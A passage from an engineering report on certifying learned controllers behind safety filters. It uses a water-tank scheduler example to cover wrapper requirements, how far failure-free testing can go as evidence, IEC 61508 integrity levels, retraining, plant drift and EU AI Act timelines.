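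AI agents have also flown the X-62 itself. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent using real sensor data intercepted a live target 27 times across eight flights. The release does not mention a filter. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a safety pilot is aboard every test flight.

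A parallel programme in April 2026 came closer to showing a safety filter correcting an AI pilot. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), it put another company's autonomous agent on the X-62 and tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking user-set limits. The announcement does not specify whether those rules used barrier functions or ever corrected the agent in flight. The X-62 has flown a barrier-based filter and an AI pilot, but none of these accounts describes the filter correcting a neural network on a full-scale aircraft.

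### The tank's wrapper

The tank's wrapper can now have its own requirements. They cover only measured quantities and ordinary code or hardware, so engineers can test them without knowing how the scheduler works.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| W-1: At every reading from 4.68 m upwards, the wrapper must command the inlet closed, whatever the scheduler requests and whatever the pump signal shows. | Enforces C-1, with one check per second |
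| W-2: Below 4.68 m, the wrapper must limit the inflow to 0.5 × (4.70 − reading) m³/s, with the reading in metres. | Leaves the margin for faults |
| W-3: If the level signal is invalid, the wrapper must close the inlet and stop the pump. | Enforces C-2 and C-4 |
| W-4: If the pump is off and the inlet has admitted 2 m³ while the reading has risen by less than 0.10 m, the wrapper must treat the level signal as invalid. | Replaces C-5, which the filter disables |
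| W-5: If the pump is running and the reading falls to the low limit, the wrapper must open the inlet. | Enforces C-3 |
| W-6: If the scheduler sends no command for 2 seconds, the wrapper must hand its role to the old controller and keep W-1 to W-5 in force. | Prevents the reuse of an old command |
| W-7: The scheduler may take control only when the level signal is valid and the reading is below 4.50 m. | Prevents unsafe starts and repeated switching |
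| W-8: If the wrapper loses power or stops, the inlet must close and the pump must stop. | Covers failure of the wrapper |
| W-9: A high-water switch at 4.75 m or lower must close the inlet without using the level sensor or the wrapper's processor. | Meets C-6 |

W-5 also determines the maximum delay before the open command, which C-3 left unspecified. If the valve opens as slowly as it closes, the water falls 0.25 m after the command. With a low limit of 0.5 m and a sensor that reads 0.05 m too high, 0.20 m remains, so the command must come within 10 seconds after the reading reaches the limit.

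W-8 is best met by a passive control, such as a spring that shuts the valve when power fails. W-9 needs an accurate switch. A switch at 4.75 m leaves just enough height for the valve to close, so it has to be set lower by the amount of any error. The filter normally stops the water below the switch. Without the filter, every complete fill would carry the water past the switch to about 4.95 m, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Similarly, the filter in Have Leash has to keep the aircraft inside the limits of the older envelope monitor.

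The old hand switch bypasses the controller, so the wrapper and the high-water switch have to be wired between the hand switch and the valve. Otherwise, somebody filling the tank by hand has no protection.

The interface with the scheduler also needs a specification. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) places a Simplex-style layer around learned components and proposes that each component state the conditions it relies on and report "unknown" when they no longer hold. The tank's wrapper could treat an "unknown" report like a missing command and apply W-6.

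Every safeguard in the table acts through the same valve. If that valve jams open, none of them can prevent an overflow, so the tank needs a second valve or an overflow pipe that drains somewhere harmless. The wrapper's settings also depend on the plant's current equipment. If the wider inlet pipe mentioned earlier carries twice the flow, the water will rise 0.50 m while the valve responds, and the limit should drop to 4.45 m. If nobody updates the limit, the wrapper will continue to enforce the old one and the tank will overflow.

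## Testing, approval and retraining

The tank's owner now has requirements for the training team (D-1 and D-2), the scheduler (S-1 to S-6) and the wrapper (W-1 to W-9). Before the scheduler takes over the valve, the engineers have to show that the upgraded tank meets them, perhaps to an outside body that must approve the change. The evidence has to remain valid as the valve wears and the team retrains the scheduler.

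### Four kinds of evidence

A proof covers every case within its assumptions. The check of S-1 on 72,000 input combinations and the arithmetic behind the 4.70 m limit are both proofs in this sense, but neither involves the real tank. If the valve takes 30 seconds to close instead of 20, S-1 still holds but the tank can overflow. Engineers have to check such assumptions on site, for instance by timing the valve and comparing the level sensor's reading with a dipstick measurement.

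The National Academies find that formal methods do not scale to large networks, such as those that interpret camera images, so engineers have to rely on testing. The tests have to cover the operating domain, estimate error rates and check for faults in what the network has learned.

Simulation works best when it is based on the loss scenarios, because each scenario supplies a fault and a predicted result. Suppose the level sensor freezes at 4.50 m with the pump off. The filter admits 0.1 m³/s, so W-4 takes 20 seconds to detect the fault. The water may have started at 4.55 m, in which case it reaches 4.75 m by then and rises another 0.09 m while the half-open valve closes. With the high-water switch disabled, the simulated water should stop at about 4.84 m. Any other result points to a mistake in the code, the simulator or the calculation.

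Zheng and colleagues propose using proven limits to guide the choice of tests, and failed tests to find errors in the formal model. But a simulation includes only the faults somebody thought of, and good results in it may not carry over to the real plant.

Engineers can also run the scheduler on live signals while the old controller keeps operating the valve. They log the scheduler's commands instead of sending them to the valve. This trial shows whether the signals arrive on time and in the right form, and how often the wrapper would have intervened.

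A trial in which the old controller still operates the inlet cannot show what would happen if the scheduler's commands were carried out. Suppose the pump is off, the level is 3.9 m and the scheduler requests "open inlet". The old controller keeps the inlet closed, so the level stays at 3.9 m and nobody learns what the scheduler would have requested at 4.6 m. The trial could run for a year without any fill taking place while the pump is off.

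A sensible next stage is to give the scheduler limited authority. It might fill the tank only in the daytime and only to 3.0 m, with someone at the hand switch. If the scheduler failed to stop filling at 3.0 m, that person would have about 87 seconds to give the close command before an overflow became unavoidable.

Monitoring in service can catch what the other methods missed, but only after the owner has accepted the risk. The 61508 Association expects Britain's safety regulator to ask for records of every demand on a safety system and whether the system worked, along with every fault and test. The tank's wrapper should log both the request it receives from the scheduler and the command it sends. Otherwise, a dangerous request that the wrapper corrected will look like a good one.

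Some safeguards also need regular tests because their faults are hidden. The high-water switch may sit idle for years, and a broken switch looks the same as a working one until the water reaches it. The association advises testing such equipment at intervals much shorter than the time between demands.

### What clean test runs can establish

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

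(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials, p is about 0.139. A system that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts. So even in the easiest condition of the earlier RL-STPA study, 20 clean runs can establish only with 95% confidence that the simulated drone fails less than about 14% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
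|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small p, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/p, so a team that sees one failure while trying to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,000 trials in total.

The tank fills once a night, so 30,000 real fills would take 82 years. A computer can simulate that many nights, but the result applies only to the simulated tank and the mix of nights the team chose. S-2 is less strict and allows the level to reach the low limit on 1 night in 100, so 299 nights in each scenario without the level reaching that limit would be enough.

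### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 sets a range of failure rates for each safety integrity level. It uses the probability of failure on demand for a protective function that has to act no more than once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. The table shows how much failure-free testing it would take to rule out a rate above the upper end of each range.

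| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | 29 | below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | below 1 in 100 | 299 | below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

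Engineers usually show that a system meets the higher levels by calculating from the failure rates of its parts. For example, a switch might fail unnoticed once every 20 years on average. If staff test it every year, a fault stays hidden for an average of six months, so the switch is out of action about 2.5% of the time, which is in the range for level 1. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.2%, which is in the range for level 2.

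That method needs reliability data for specific items of equipment, which operators of legacy systems generally don't collect, according to the 61508 Association. The method also covers only parts that wear out or break at random. IEC 61508 deals with mistakes in software separately, through requirements on how engineers develop and check it, so a long run of tests without failures is not enough by itself to justify an integrity level for a neural network.

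The tank's engineers avoid the problem by assigning the safety functions to the wrapper and the high-water switch. But the low-demand column applies to the wrapper only if the scheduler rarely makes a dangerous request. If the scheduler makes one every night, the wrapper has to meet the hourly figures.

### Why the old logs are not trials of the new controller

Suppose the plant's archive covers ten years, or about 3,650 nights, without an overflow. The formula would put the overflow rate below 0.08% a night, and the owner may wrongly assume that this limit also applies to the upgraded tank.

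Those nights were a test of the old controller, whose commands determined which levels the tank reached. A different controller would have taken the tank to different levels. The archive contains hardly any fills with the pump off, so there are almost no trials of that case.

The number of rows in the archive overstates the number of trials, too. One reading a second gives over 31 million rows a year, but successive readings are nearly identical, and a four-minute fill is one trial rather than 240. The team also cannot test the scheduler on nights used to train it.

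The logs are still good evidence of how the remaining parts behave, such as how long the valve takes to close. IEC 61508 has a "proven in use" argument for equipment with a suitable operating history, and according to IEC, the third edition adds new wording and examples for it. The valve might qualify if somebody recorded its faults, but the scheduler has no operating history.

### Moving the burden of proof to the wrapper

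Approval criteria written before run-time assurance may not say what to do with a wrapper. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked on this problem for MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the control function directly against the aircraft:

C_v ∧ V_v ∴ V_p

C_v stands for the verified properties of the controller, V_v for those of the vehicle, and V_p for the safety properties that the approval is meant to secure. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∴ means "therefore". A filter between the controller and the vehicle changes the reasoning:

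C′_v ∧ R_v ∧ V′_v ∴ V_p

R_v stands for the filter's verified properties, and the primes mark sets of properties that may be easier to verify. For the tank, the overflow substitution would look like this.

| Term | Property of the tank |
|---|---|
| C_v | The scheduler never requests an inflow that leads to an overflow |
| C′_v | The scheduler's requests arrive in the agreed format |
| R_v | The wrapper commands the inlet closed from 4.68 m upwards |
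| V′_v | The valve closes within 20 seconds and the sensor reads within 0.05 m |

Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex neural network could not practically meet with the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function. They wrote an assurance argument for these two criteria, which is a tree that divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them.

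The main claim is that the network and filter together are safe even when the network gives an unsafe command, because every command passes through the filter, which sends on only those that satisfy the safety constraints. This depends on a published algorithm, a correct barrier function for each constraint, and the filter's ability to satisfy all the constraints at once. The last step is induction: if the aircraft's present state satisfies the barrier functions, the filter can find a command that keeps them satisfied at the next step.

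The engineers have to show that the constraints are right, that the models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind are good enough, that they know the delays, and that the filter finishes its calculation in time. This replaces verifying the network's commands in every state. The paper gives a total of 51 pieces of evidence, although its breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is mathematical proof and analysis, and one item is a set of STPA tables.

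Rowanhill and colleagues justify this effort by saying that the alternative is "hundreds of billions of hours of testing", though the study they cite counts miles of driving, not hours. The exact figure hardly matters, because the earlier table already gives 34,000 years of testing for level 4.

Rowanhill and colleagues class everything except the data recorder as supporting safety, so engineers still have to verify the network's timing and its links to other parts.

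The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because a filter prevents only the hazards that its constraints describe. The tank's wrapper guards against overflow and a dry pump, but it would let the inlet open while a person is inside. The argument also depends on the vehicle carrying out the filter's command, so it does not cover a jammed valve.

The paper is also more a plan for approval than an example of approval. Its architecture is abstract, future applicants would have to collect the evidence, and it reports no acceptance by an airworthiness authority. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other relevant sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour.

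### Standards and law in late 2026

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has no compliance route designed for learned software. Its software part rates the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level 2 and above. The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of that edition's first part, which refers to three classes of software technology. Roughly, engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods that are already known, and class III has no adequate set of known methods. The draft covers class I, and covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software,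 although integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. A small scheduler whose every output engineers can check arguably fits class II better than a camera network does.

TS 22440 is the successor to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The tank belongs to the second group. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and does not set requirements. BSI describes TS 22440 as having the same scope, with specific details on machine learning. The third part of TS 22440, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The new IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II and may therefore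 appear before TS 22440 is complete.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers learned components that assist people or work in a team with them, but only if they are trained offline and frozen before approval. EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in late 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which also starts with components trained offline. Under either approach, a retrained component is a new version that needs its own evidence.

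The EU's AI Act allows learned safety components. It classifies those in critical infrastructure and many regulated products as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. According to a European Parliament summary, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components embedded in products under EU safety legislation.

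Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places critical infrastructure in the first group and lifts in the second. A learned safety component in a public water supply would therefore face the 2027 date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations.

It is less clear whether the tank's scheduler is a safety component. The amended definition, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. The wrapper performs the safety functions, but a lawyer could argue that a scheduler able to request an overflow still endangers people. The owner shouldn't assume that the wrapper takes the scheduler outside the Act.

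Companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover, but most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

| Rules | Is a learned part allowed in a safety function? | What do changes require? |
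|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | No specific route in the 2010 edition; the draft allows class I, and class II with TS 22440 | An analysis of the impact on safety, then a return to the affected stages of development |
| TR 5469 | It describes methods without granting permission | No requirements |
| EASA, and SAE with EUROCAE | Their guidance and drafts provide for frozen components | New evidence for each new version |
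| EU AI Act | Yes, with the high-risk duties | A substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment |

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. An owner who installs the scheduler in 2027 could therefore bring it under the Act by redesigning it in 2029. For systems that keep learning, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them, so owners have a reason to plan retraining before they seek approval.

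### Retraining as a design change

Retraining replaces the numbers that determine what the scheduler does, even if the file name and the wiring stay the same, so the engineers should treat the retrained scheduler as a new part. How much they have to recheck depends on what else changed.

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New training data, same inputs | D-1, D-2 and S-1 to S-6; the number of requests that the wrapper corrects |
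| A new input, such as a weather forecast | All of the above, and the fourth step of STPA for faults in the new input |
| New wrapper code or settings | W-1 to W-9, and every simulated loss scenario |
| A new pipe, valve, pump or sensor | The calculated limits and the simulator first, then all of the above |

Some of these checks are easy to repeat. S-1 takes the same 72,000 runs of the network, and a forecast with 100 possible values would raise that to 7.2 million, which is still practical. S-2 and S-5 need new simulated nights and new records.

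Testing repeated versions also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A scheduler that fails on 1% of nights has a 5% chance of passing 299 nights without a failure. If the team trains 20 such versions and tests each on new nights, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even though that version is no safer than the others. Reusing the same nights is worse, because the team may tune the scheduler to them. Somebody outside the training team should hold back a set of nights for the final version and record how many versions failed earlier tests. The team should also keep every scenario that an earlier version failed, since retraining can bring old faults back.

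The National Academies also say that when a system encounters new kinds of objects, its developers need new data for verification as well as for training. On the tank, a contractor who adds last winter's records to the training set should hold some of them back for testing.

### Drift in an ageing plant

Evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the scheduler. Each extra second before the valve moves adds 0.02 m to the water's rise, and each extra second the valve takes to close adds 0.01 m. If the delay grows from 5 to 6 seconds and the closing time from 15 to 20, the worst case rises from 5.00 m to 5.07 m. The proof of S-1 is still correct, but S-1 no longer prevents an overflow.

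The filter normally keeps the inlet nearly shut at that level, but it relies on the same valve. If the valve takes longer than 20 seconds to close, it can't reduce the flow as fast as the filter requires.

A worn pump causes a less obvious problem, because the analysis assumed that the level cannot rise while the pump is running. If wear reduces the pump's flow from 0.20 to 0.16 m³/s, the level rises by 0.004 m every second with the inlet fully open. If the level sensor then freezes at 4.20 m, W-4 does not respond, because it checks for a frozen sensor only when the pump is off. The tank overflows in a little over three minutes unless the high-water switch works.

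Ageing can also change how often the scheduler encounters difficult cases. The National Academies point out that training gives little weight to rare cases, so the error rate rises when they become common. Suppose the wrapper corrects the scheduler on 0.1% of ordinary nights and on 10% of nights when the pump stops. If the pump stops on 1 night in 100, the wrapper acts on about 0.2% of all nights. If an ageing pump stops on 1 night in 10, the wrapper acts on about 1.1%, even though neither the scheduler nor the wrapper has changed.

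The engineers can detect much of this drift by measuring the quantities on which the limits are based. The wrapper can record the valve's delay and closing time at each closure, and staff can check the pump's flow and the sensor's error on a schedule. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping specifications under version control together with the model, its training data, its operating domain and the evidence from service. For the tank, each approved version of the scheduler would have a record of the valve timings, pump flow and pipe size assumed in its evidence.

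Suppose the log shows that the valve now closes in 17 seconds instead of 15. The limit in S-1 drops from 4.70 m to 4.68 m, and the wrapper's cut-off drops from 4.68 m to 4.66 m. The high-water switch also has to move down by 0.02 m. The engineers have 4,000 more input combinations to check for S-1. A scheduler trained to stop at 4.70 m may well request an open inlet at 4.69 m, and it would then fail a requirement it met when installed.
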